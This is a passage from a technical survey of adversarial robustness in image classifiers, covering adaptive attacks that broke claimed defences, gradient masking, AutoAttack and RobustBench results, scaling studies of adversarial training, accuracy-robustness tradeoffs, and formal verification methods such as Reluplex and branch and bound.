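By 2020, developers tested nearly every new defence against an adaptive attack, one designed to defeat that particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, retested thirteen of these defences and found that all of them performed worse than claimed. They chose the defences for variety, so the result does not estimate how often defences fail in general. It does show that an attack described as adaptive can still be weak. The developers of twelve of the defences replied and confirmed the results.

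None of these attacks needed new mathematics. One defence blended each image with random other images and averaged the network's answers. Its developers reported about 57% accuracy under attack, against 42.5% for the same network without blending. They had tested it by running several attacks that each failed and averaging the images those attacks produced. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran a single attack that averaged over the blends at every step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, removing nearly all of the gain.

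Another defence tried to detect adversarial inputs, and its developers claimed that it caught 71.4% of attacks. But the detector was partly responding to the unusually high confidence with which the network tends to classify images produced by PGD. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered images so that the network's scores on each one matched its scores on an ordinary image of another class, and they also allowed for the detector's random noise. The detector caught none of these altered images.

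Some defences were first tested with attacks that optimised the wrong objective. Asymmetrical adversarial training, for example, used a separate detector for each class and predicted the class whose detector gave the highest score. The original attack raised the score of the strongest wrong detector, but it could do this by raising every detector's score equally, which would leave the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%.

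Doubling the number of steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point, so Tramèr and colleagues thought a much lower figure was unlikely. They acknowledged that without a certificate the evaluation would always be empirical.

They also warned researchers against reusing old adaptive attacks as a standard test, because for any given attack someone can build a defence that blocks it without being robust. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), for example, proposes a defence that gives attackers a consistently misleading score. It tests the defence with Expectation over Transformation, which relies on averaging, and with a second attack that reverses direction when progress stalls. As the paper explains, averaging removes random variation but not a consistent bias, so surviving the first attack is weak evidence that this defence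 is robust. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which concerns the same kind of attacker, reports that adaptive attacks bypass an earlier leading defence.

### When the attack used in training is too weak

Several of the retested defences combined adversarial training with another component. The extra component often made the training attack less effective, so the network trained on weaker adversarial examples. All four defences in the table were claimed to be robust on CIFAR-10 to perturbations of about 8/255.

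| Defence, with adversarial training | Accuracy in original tests | Accuracy in retest |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 80% | 30% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 50% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% |

All four defences ended up less robust than a network with PGD training alone. k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values survive and make the scores jump, which its designers intended as a way to disrupt gradients. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of each image to find the overall slope beneath the jumps. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs them. The retest averaged over 40 random deletions at each step, whereas the attack used in training did not average.

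Adversarial training can produce gradient masking without any extra component if its inner search takes only one step. Training can then turn the gradient away from the adversarial examples, which lowers the loss at the point the step reaches but leaves the examples in place. Uesato and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Tramèr and others in which one-step training masked gradients in this way unless each search began at a random point.

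Random starts do not fully solve the problem. In *Fast Is Better Than Free* (2020), Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter found that one-step training with random starts could rival PGD training with much less computation, but that it sometimes failed suddenly, which they called catastrophic overfitting. Within about one pass through the training data, accuracy under PGD dropped to almost zero while accuracy under the one-step attack stayed high, so a developer who tested only with the training attack would have missed the failure.

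Wong and colleagues recommended keeping the step size moderate, periodically running PGD on a small batch of training images, and stopping when accuracy under PGD collapsed. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) later used Wong and colleagues' training method with steps 1.25 times the limit. Training with several attack steps is another remedy, but it gives up much of the saving in computation. The PGD check can also miss problems, because it detects only a collapse that PGD can expose.

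### Warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence may be masking its gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attacker without access to the network does better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
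- Raising the limit does not make the attack more successful.

The signs can show that a test is faulty. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked networks that classify ballot images. With the limit on pixel changes set at 255/255, the attacker could replace any image with any other, so accuracy should have fallen to zero. One iterative attack left a network at 16%. This pointed to a fault in the attack, and the researchers then developed a better one.

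A defence can show none of the five signs and still have unsound gradients, and Athalye and colleagues said that their list might not cover every case. Developers of new defences nevertheless began to treat the list as a test to pass. Popovic and colleagues found a counterexample in Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside a network and shows none of the five signs. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with a limit of 4/255. Under a standard PGD attack, noise in the weights appeared to raise accuracy from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy was 44.50%, lower than without the defence.

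Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged attacks to the checklist, but say even this may not catch every case. Papers still draw positive conclusions from such checks. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) takes similar results across several kinds of attack as an indication of "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking". Those results make some common forms of masking less likely but cannot rule out the others.

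Defences can also mask their gradients to different degrees. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One did well against attacks that used its own gradients but failed against attacks that did not. Another resisted attacks much better, and its true gradients usually gave the strongest attack or came close. But at a perturbation limit of 16/255, gradients from a substitute network sometimes worked better, so at that limit the second defence was also masking its gradients to some extent.

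### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Hand-designed attacks take skill and time, and results from different papers are hard to compare. Croce and Hein observed that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 testing guidelines by Carlini and colleagues could evaluate a defence poorly. In response, they built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Each attack runs only on the images the previous ones failed to break.

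Two of the four attacks are forms of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. They start with steps of twice the perturbation limit, and halve them if fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving. After each reduction, they return to the best point found so far. One version tries to raise the usual loss, while the other tries to lower the correct class's lead over another class, divided by a measure of how spread out the top scores are. Multiplying every score by the same constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so inflated scores like those of a distilled network no longer stop the attack.

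Of the remaining two attacks, FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, and Square Attack uses no gradients, only up to 5,000 queries to the network. Croce and Hein ran the full set of attacks on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They proposed it as the minimum test for a new defence.

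RobustBench turned this test into a public leaderboard. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) excluded three types of defence that AutoAttack could not evaluate reliably: networks whose gradients are zero, networks that behave randomly, and networks that run an optimisation for every input. The leaderboard flags results that may be unreliable, accepts attacks submitted by others, and shows, next to the AutoAttack figure, the lowest accuracy anyone has found. For the top three CIFAR-10 networks in an early version, a further attack lowered accuracy by at most 0.06 points. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind.

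These small differences suggest that AutoAttack is close to the strongest known attack on conventional adversarially trained networks. They are much weaker evidence of how it performs on unfamiliar designs. Four defences were tested both with AutoAttack and with attacks that Tramèr and colleagues designed by hand. On two of them, the hand-designed attacks succeeded completely, but AutoAttack succeeded only partly. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to defences that detect and reject suspicious inputs.

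Developers can also adjust a design until the four attacks fail, perhaps without meaning to exploit them, which is one reason Croce and colleagues ask for outside attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces the hand-picked set with one that a program assembles, though even a well-chosen set can only test robustness, not prove it.

### The comparison with cryptography

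People already trust important systems without proof. Nobody has proved that AES, a cipher widely used on the internet, is secure. Trust in it rests largely on more than two decades of public attempts to break it. PGD adversarial training has a similar but shorter record. It held up in both 2018 studies, Croce and Hein named it in 2020 as one of the few approaches that nobody had defeated, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says it "remains empirically robust".

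A record like this is evidence that a defence's claim is true. Suppose that skilled attackers break 90% of the defences whose claims are false. They are then ten times as likely to fail against a defence if its claim is true as if it is false, so their failure should multiply the odds that the claim is true by ten. The 90% is only an illustration, but the retests make a high figure plausible for defences like the ones they covered. Researchers who reduced the accuracy of other defences to zero had a fair chance of exposing any masking in PGD training too.

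The number of failed attacks matters less than their variety. The image-cleaning defence resisted more than 100 attacks in a competition, but had 0% accuracy against one later attacker who knew how it worked. None of the earlier attackers had known this, so more attacks like theirs would have added little evidence that the defence was robust.

Cryptographers also concentrate on one published cipher that everyone then uses, whereas each training run produces a new network. For years, researchers tried new attacks mainly on the public networks from Mądry and colleagues and from the TRADES paper. Croce and colleagues thought this sample was too small and suspected that some attacks were overfitted to those networks. The long record of testing is good evidence about those particular weights but weaker evidence about a new network, especially if its developer has changed the training attack.

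The comparison with ciphers is weakest on what counts as surviving an attack. People would call a cipher broken if an attacker could read half the messages. PGD training was said to survive its 2018 retests because accuracy stayed near the published 47%, which means the network failed on more than half of the test images. The record lets us estimate how often such a network fails under small pixel changes, but it gives no reason to expect the same failure rate under a different threat model.

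## Experiments on image classifiers

Researchers have studied adversarial training longest on CIFAR-10, usually letting an attacker change each colour value by up to 8/255. In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended networks for this setting. The table gives the lowest accuracy under attack that RobustBench reported for five of them and for an ordinary network.

| Training | Extra images | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked |
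|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (2019) | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| With unlabelled images (2019) | Real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| With synthetic images (2023) | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| With synthetic images (2024) | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Adversarial training has raised accuracy under attack from zero to 73.71%, and the largest gains since 2019 came with extra training images. Progress has since slowed. The network that reached 73.71% dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026.

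A later paper, *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), briefly seemed to do better. It added an operator to adversarially trained networks to remove small variations in their internal values. Attacks exploit these variations, but ordinary classification hardly needs them. Under AutoAttack, accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. A further attack then replaced the operator with a smooth substitute when computing gradients, as Athalye and colleagues had done with thermometer encoding, and accuracy fell to 73.10%, lower than without the operator. RobustBench shows the same reversal for a second CIFAR-10 network and for one trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. In all three cases, AutoAttack had missed adversarial examples that a better search could find.

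*VanillaBench* lists 62.12% as the highest AutoAttack accuracy on the ImageNet leaderboard, where the perturbation limit is 4/255. The previous record was 59.56%, according to Amini and colleagues. The new figure comes from the same operator, so the CIFAR results are a good reason to doubt the gain. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported beating earlier ImageNet records by 11.4 percentage points, which puts accuracy at about 71%, using a network with about a billion weights and a dataset of about a billion images.

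### Robust overfitting

A network can resist attacks on the images it trained on and still fail on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter reported in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020) that partway through PGD training, accuracy under attack peaks on test images and starts to fall, while it keeps rising on training images. They called this robust overfitting.

Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this can happen when the search is working well and the network has become more robust on the training images. That robustness does not extend to other images, so neither a stronger attack on the training set nor a certificate for every image in it would reveal the problem.

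Developers can limit the damage by setting some images aside, attacking them at intervals during training, and keeping the version of the network that classifies the attacked images most accurately. Rice and colleagues argued that this precaution gives PGD training most of the improvement that newer methods had claimed over it. Their entry on the leaderboard has 53.42% accuracy under attack, compared with 53.08% for TRADES, although the two networks differ in size.

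### Why robustness takes more data

A linear model shows why a network may need many more examples to become robust than to become accurate. Suppose each input is a list of 100,000 numbers, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The model's weights are the average of the training inputs after each is multiplied by its label.

With a single training input, each weight is a useful value of 1 plus noise ten times as large. The model still labels about 99.9% of new inputs correctly, because the noise mostly cancels out over 100,000 numbers. If an attacker may change each number by 0.5, accuracy drops to zero. The attack's effect depends on the absolute size of every weight, including the noise, so the noise adds up instead of cancelling. A typical score for the correct label is 100,000, and the attack lowers it by about 400,000.

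With 100 training inputs, the noise in each weight is only as large as the useful value. The attack now lowers the score by about 58,000, and nearly every input keeps its correct label. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved a similar result in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). In their model, one example is enough for good ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows with the number of values in each input.

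*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) contributed two networks of identical design to the leaderboard, which allow a fairly clean comparison on real images. The network trained with extra images is more accurate than the one trained without them, both under attack (65.87% versus 57.14%) and without an attack (91.10% versus 85.29%).

Labelled photographs are scarce, so later work used generative models to produce new images of a requested class. Adding images, whether real or generated, makes it more likely, but not certain, that robustness on the training set carries over to untested inputs.

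### How far more computation could go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether larger networks and datasets could close the remaining gap on CIFAR-10. They trained eight WideResNets, a common design for this task, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They trained every network with TRADES against a ten-step PGD attack, which requires about nine times as much computation per step as ordinary training. They used almost every image only once per network, so they could measure how much an additional new image helped.

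The experiments used seven generator settings of different quality, measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and is 0 when those statistics match. The generators' FIDs ranged from 35.54 to 1.65.

The researchers then fitted a formula for the loss on test images, which combines the loss on the originals with the effect of a 40-step PGD attack. With N for the number of weights, D for the number of training images and F for the FID, the fitted formula is

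L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + F)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + F)^0.16.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third depends only on image quality, so it is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and images. The formula also predicted the losses for two generator settings the researchers had left out of the fit, though it fitted poorly when they included the worst generator.

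Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Training computation is proportional to N × D, so halving both terms takes more than 350 times as much computation.

According to the formula, the previous record-holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training set. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights on more images and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. Another network, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7%. In their largest run, they trained a network with 366 million weights on 500 million examples, drawn from 300 million distinct synthetic images and some CIFAR-10 photographs. Its accuracy of 73.71% was still the highest in the table in 2026.

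To predict accuracy, they fitted a straight line to their results:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L.

With perfect synthetic images and no limit on size, the two formulas give a loss of 0.48, and accuracy levels off at about 90%. This limit is uncertain, as an alternative loss formula fitted to the experiments gives a loss of 0.52 with perfect images, or about 87% accuracy. With the study's best generator instead of a perfect one, the original two formulas give about 84%. These figures describe one method of training one family of networks, and a different method could have a higher limit.

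Bartoldson and colleagues also put human performance at about 90%, and estimated that training a network to match it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They equate that to about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. By their formula for training computation, it is about 700 million times what their best network used. Such a long extrapolation could easily be wrong by a large factor, but the estimate would have to be many thousands of times too high for scaling alone to be a practical way to reach human performance.

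Later results have neither confirmed nor contradicted the plateau. The CIFAR-10 record has stood for two years, which fits the prediction of slow growth, but this may also be because few people have tried to beat it. *VanillaBench* notes that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024. The large gain Wang reported on ImageNet suggests that scale still helps considerably on a harder task where accuracy under attack started lower.

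### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

A network should not score 100% on this test if some attacked images really have changed class. To find out how often that happens, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, classified the attacked versions.

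On average, the three people were correct about 64% of the time. If they had also correctly classified all 7,371 images that the network got right under attack, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, which is where the 90% figure for human performance comes from.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four raters gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class. One attacked picture of a horse, for example, looked like a dog. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

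In these images, changes within the usual limit of 8/255 alter what the image shows, which the limit is supposed to prevent. The leaderboard counts the network's answer as a failure even where people would give the same answer. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy under attack rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. Certificates have the same problem. In the example above, a proof that the network answers "horse" for every allowed change would also prove that it answers "horse" for a picture of a dog. A better search or a larger test set cannot fix this, because the threat model requires the original label even when an allowed change alters what the image shows.

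The study is too small to establish how many images are affected. All three participants worked on the project, and they also misclassified some of the unaltered images, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. The 90% figure also does not measure how robust people are, because AutoAttack designed the changes to fool the network, not people. The close match between the human figure and the predicted plateau may be partly luck, since the predicted plateau varies by several points depending on the formula used.

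### The cost in ordinary accuracy

*VanillaBench* measured how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on unperturbed images by comparing networks on RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same design. Where no accuracy figure existed for the exact design, it used a network of a related design.

| Dataset and limit | Mean loss of ordinary accuracy | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|
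| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

These averages include many old networks, and recent ones do better. The leading CIFAR-10 network has 93.68% ordinary accuracy, about one percentage point below the ordinary network on the same leaderboard. But it is much larger and was trained on 300 million extra images, so the gap understates how much adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy.

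Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when a classifier is made robust. In a numerical version of their argument, each input has one strong feature, either +1 or −1, which matches the label 95% of the time. It also has 400 weak features, each equal to 0.15 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Added together, the weak features indicate the right label about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move each feature by up to 0.3 cannot reverse the strong one, but can shift the average of each weak feature from 0.15 to −0.15 times the label. The weak features then have the same distribution as they would for the opposite label.

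Any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is wrong on only 1% of inputs. The strong feature is misleading on 5% of inputs, so the classifier must follow the weak features on at least four-fifths of those. When an attacker reverses the weak features of an input whose strong feature is right, the result looks just like one of these misleading inputs. The classifier again follows the weak features at least four times in five, which now gives the wrong answer. Its accuracy under attack therefore cannot exceed 19%. A classifier that used only the strong feature would have 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

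The mathematics is sound, but it depends on the attacker being able to make one class look like the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied that an attacker cannot do this in standard image datasets, because images of different classes are more than twice the usual limit, ε, apart. A classifier can then be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust by giving each input the label of the nearest genuine image. An attacked image is within ε of its original, and every image of another class is more than ε away, so the label never changes. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), Mangal, Leino and colleagues build on this result and argue that, in theory, such a classifier can also be efficient to certify.

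This reply shows that a good classifier exists, but not that training will find it. The nearest-image rule needs a correct label for every image that could appear, and a developer has only a sample. The deceptive images in the scaling study also count against the assumption of separation, because if a slightly altered horse is a convincing picture of a dog, some pictures of horses and dogs are closer together than that assumption allows. But there were fewer than 300 such images among 10,000, so overlap between the classes cannot explain much of the present loss of accuracy. Most of that loss probably comes from limited data and imperfect training, and could in principle be recovered.

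Adversarial training makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs, but it helps only against attackers who stay within the rules used in training. Whether it is worthwhile therefore depends on how well those rules describe the attackers the system will face.

### Changes outside the training rules

A limit on each colour value covers only some of the ways to alter an image. RobustBench has a separate CIFAR-10 track that limits the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to 0.5, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. Under this limit, an attacker can change one value by about 128/255 if it changes nothing else, which is about sixteen times the usual limit of 8/255. But the attacker can't change all 3,072 values by 8/255, as the usual limit allows, because that gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.74.

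Everyday changes to an image can exceed both limits. Shifting it sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white at a sharp edge, and fog or a change of lighting alters almost every pixel. A certificate for 8/255 does not cover these changes.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in a simple statistical model, gaining robustness to one kind of change can mean losing robustness to another. In experiments with several measures of distance and with rotations and shifts, networks trained against many kinds of attack at once were less robust to each kind than networks trained against that kind alone. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues introduced attacks that imitate fog and snow, in which the attacker chooses the pattern. They found that robustness to small pixel changes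 was a poor guide to robustness to these attacks.

*Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points between different measures of distance, over ten CIFAR-10 networks from the leaderboard. This figure is only a rough guide to the size of the problem, because the paper's table lists one of these networks at 64.58% accuracy under attack, while RobustBench lists it at 60.73%.

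Adversarial training does give some protection against kinds of change absent from training. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that changes to a network's design and training scheme improved robustness even more under distance measures not used in training than under the one that was. Wang likewise reported beating the previous record by more for Euclidean distance (14.2 points) and the sum of all the changes (12.9 points) than for the usual limit (11.4 points). A developer can reasonably hope for some benefit against an unfamiliar attack, but has to measure it for each kind of change.

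Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested robust ImageNet networks with pictures from a generative model trained to produce realistic images, rather than starting from photographs. They searched the model's inputs for pictures that two robust networks would confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "golden retriever". The search needed only the networks' outputs, so gradient masking could not hinder it. They obtained 1,008 pictures using four networks with AutoAttack accuracies between 42.2% and 62.3%. Sixty people then each chose between the two classes for some of the pictures.

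On the pictures aimed at it, each of the four networks agreed with individual people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority view of the other participants agreed with them at least 85% of the time. The networks' figures are less damning than they look, because the two networks being compared always gave opposite answers. Exactly one of them agreed with whichever class a person chose, so the average had to be 50%. The experiment does show that none of the four did clearly better than the others, and that people mostly agreed about pictures on which the networks were split.

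The better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Many of these pictures are probably far from any test photograph, so a stronger attack within the 4/255 limit would not have found them, and certificates for the test photographs would not have ruled them out.

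## Formal verification of trained networks

To certify an image, a verifier has to cover the whole perturbation set. It uses the network's formulas to analyze all those inputs at once, without running the network on each one.

Most verifiers handle networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs max(0, z) for an input z, so it leaves a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and it is linear in both states. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the whole network becomes one linear formula, whose lowest value over a box of inputs is easy to compute. Verification is difficult because there are a great many possible combinations of states.

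### Exact methods

An earlier example had the score 2x₁ − x₂ − 30·max(0, x₁ − 1.2), with each coordinate between 0.75 and 1.25, and PGD missed its adversarial example from nine starting points in ten. An exact method checks both states of the hidden unit. When the unit is off, x₁ is at most 1.2 and the minimum score is 0.25. When it is on, the score is 36 − 28x₁ − x₂, and its minimum is −0.25, at (1.25, 1.25). These two short calculations are certain to find the adversarial example. If both minimums had been positive, they would have proved the model robust.

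Constraint solvers automate this kind of reasoning. The user supplies the network, the perturbation set and the statement "the margin is zero or less" as a list of conditions, and the solver looks for an input that meets them all, which would be an adversarial example. If the solver proves that the conditions contradict each other, that proof is a certificate. Reluplex, a solver published by Katz and others in 2017, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear optimisation, to handle ReLUs.

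Mixed-integer programming represents each unit's state by a variable a that must be either 0 or 1. For a ReLU with output h and an input z between −1 and 1, four conditions are enough:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ a, h ≤ z + 1 − a.

If a = 0, then h = 0 and z must be zero or less. If a = 1, then h = z and z must be zero or more. The solver minimises the margin subject to these conditions for every unit in the network.

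A hundred units have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of states. Solvers rule out most of them in large groups, but the rest can still take too long to check. In the 2020 survey by Li and colleagues, no exact method scaled beyond CIFAR-10, and some reached only the handwritten digits of MNIST.

### Interval and linear bounds

A verifier can save time by computing only a guaranteed lower bound on the margin. Suppose a network takes a single number x, which the attacker may set anywhere from −1 to 1. The network has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, that both equal max(0, x), and its margin is 0.5 + h₁ − h₂. The two units always cancel, so the margin is 0.5 for every x and the network is robust.

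Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, one layer at a time. Here both hidden units lie between 0 and 1. The lowest margin consistent with those ranges is 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, and the highest is 0.5 + 1 − 0 = 1.5. Because the lower bound is negative, the method fails to prove that the margin stays positive.

The interval calculation has not found an adversarial example either. A margin of −0.5 would need h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 at the same time, and no x produces both. The intervals include impossible cases because they are computed separately for each unit, although the two units rise and fall together. A failed proof may therefore reflect a weakness in the proof method rather than in the network.

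The error grows with depth. If every unit sums 100 inputs with weights of size 0.1, an uncertainty of ±0.01 in each input becomes ±0.1 after one layer and ±100 after four, unless some units are inactive and limit the growth. The real effect of a small change is usually far smaller because many of the contributions cancel.

Linear bounds preserve some of the cancellation. The verifier encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and keeps both as formulas in x. For x between −1 and 1, the upper line is (x + 1)/2, and the lower line can be αx for any slope α from 0 to 1. Using the lower line for h₁ and the upper line for h₂ gives

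margin ≥ 0.5 + αx − (x + 1)/2 = (α − 0.5)x.

If α is 0 or 1, the lowest value is −0.5, no better than before. If α is 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound rises to 0. No other slope gives a higher bound, so linear bounds narrowly fail to certify the network even though its margin never drops below 0.5.

### Branch and bound

The verifier can close this gap by splitting the problem at x = 0. When x is zero or less, both units are off and the margin is 0.5. When x is zero or more, both units equal x and the margin is 0.5 + x − x, which is again 0.5. The margin is positive in both cases, so the network is robust over the whole range.

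The split works here only because the verifier keeps the units as formulas. With plain intervals, the half from 0 to 1 still gives a bound of −0.5. Narrower pieces would fix this, since a piece of width w gives a bound of 0.5 − w, so cutting 0 to 1 into three equal pieces is enough. But for an image with 3,072 input values, cutting each value's range in half would make 2³⁰⁷² pieces, so verifiers for image classifiers usually split hidden units instead.

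Branch and bound first computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set and stops if the bound is above zero. Otherwise it picks an undecided unit, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and computes a new and usually tighter bound for each. It drops every case it has proved safe and splits the rest again. It returns a certificate if every case is safe, or an adversarial example if it finds an input with a negative margin. The method is complete, because no approximation remains once the state of every unit is fixed, but in practice it often reaches its time limit before finding either.

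Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the program α,β-CROWN came first that year. It uses gradient steps to choose slopes like the α in the example and feeds the conditions from each split back into the linear bounds. For smaller networks it can also use mixed-integer programming.

### How close attacks come to the proved minimum

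An exact verifier can also measure how good an attack is. It starts with a distance at which an attack has found an adversarial example, tests whether one exists within half that distance, and keeps narrowing the range until it locates the nearest one. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, did this with Reluplex for two small digit classifiers of the same design, one trained normally and the other with PGD. Each had about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units.

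They chose ten digits and tried to turn each into all nine wrong labels, which made 90 cases per network. An attack by Carlini and Wagner supplied the starting distance, measured as the largest change to any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Reluplex then searched for a nearer example until its answer was accurate to 0.001. It finished for both networks in 35 of the 90 cases, with these average distances:

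| Training | Nearest example found by the attack | Proved minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| PGD | 0.18 | 0.165 |

PGD training increased the distance to the nearest adversarial example about 4.2-fold. Gradient masking cannot explain this, because the right-hand column does not depend on how well an attack searches. No future attack can change the result for those 35 cases. In seven of those cases, however, training brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by 12.8% on average.

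The 35 cases are not a random sample of the 90. Reluplex tended to finish on the ordinary network when an adversarial example was close by, which may inflate the improvement. Over all 90 cases, the distance the attack found rose by a factor of about 3.5, from 0.063 to 0.219.

For both networks, the proved minimum distance was on average about 12% below the distance the attack had found. Carlini and colleagues saw no sign that PGD training had made the network unusually hard to attack, and they took the small gap as support for the conjecture by Mądry and colleagues that gradient attacks find close to the worst case. This evidence comes only from very small networks. Despite the 12% average, in many cases the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack had found.

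A miss of that size can make a test wrongly count an image as safe. This would happen if the test's limit were 0.15 and the attack found nothing nearer than 0.20 when an adversarial example existed at 0.12. Repeating the attack would not have helped much here, because the gradient initially led away from the nearest example and taking random steps first made little difference. The misses also clustered by image. For one picture of a 9, the true minimum distance was 21% to 47% below the attack's result, depending on the target label.

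*Reluplex* was slow, but later exact methods can handle larger networks. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) credits Tjeng et al. and Xiao et al. with more efficient ways to find the nearest adversarial example.

### Why adversarially trained networks are hard to verify

The running time of branch and bound depends largely on how many units it may have to split. A unit is stable if its input keeps the same sign throughout the perturbation set. Because a stable unit is always on or always off, the verifier can use the unit's exact formula without a split. If the verifier's range for the input includes zero, the verifier has to allow for both states. Loose bounds in the early layers therefore leave more units undecided in later layers, which loosens the later bounds too.

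The adversarial training loss has no term that rewards stable units or narrow bounds. Training lowers the loss at the points an attack finds, and a network can reach a low loss there through cancellation, as in the example with h₁ and h₂. Such a network may be robust even though the verifier cannot prove it.

Relusplitter, a program that supplied some of the problems for the 2026 competition, makes a network harder to verify without changing its robustness. It turns some stable units into unstable ones while keeping the output for every input the same, so the new network has exactly the same adversarial examples as the original.

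Adversarial training does not always make verification harder. In the digit experiment, Reluplex finished 81 of 90 cases on the PGD-trained network and 38 on the ordinary one. Carlini and colleagues suspected that this was because fewer units in the PGD-trained network switched state between a digit and its adversarial example, but they found no significant difference and left the result unexplained. The failures that De Palma and others report involve much larger networks, and adversarially trained networks are usually compared with networks trained to be easy to verify.

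### Training for proof

Certified training puts a verifier's bound into the loss. In the example with two hidden units, the interval bound of −0.5 gives a logistic loss of 0.974, whereas the true worst-case loss is 0.474. If training can adjust the weights a and b in the margin 0.5 + a·h₁ − b·h₂, both starting at 1, it lowers b, because the interval bound is 0.5 − b. Once b is below 0.5, the bound is positive, which proves the network safe.

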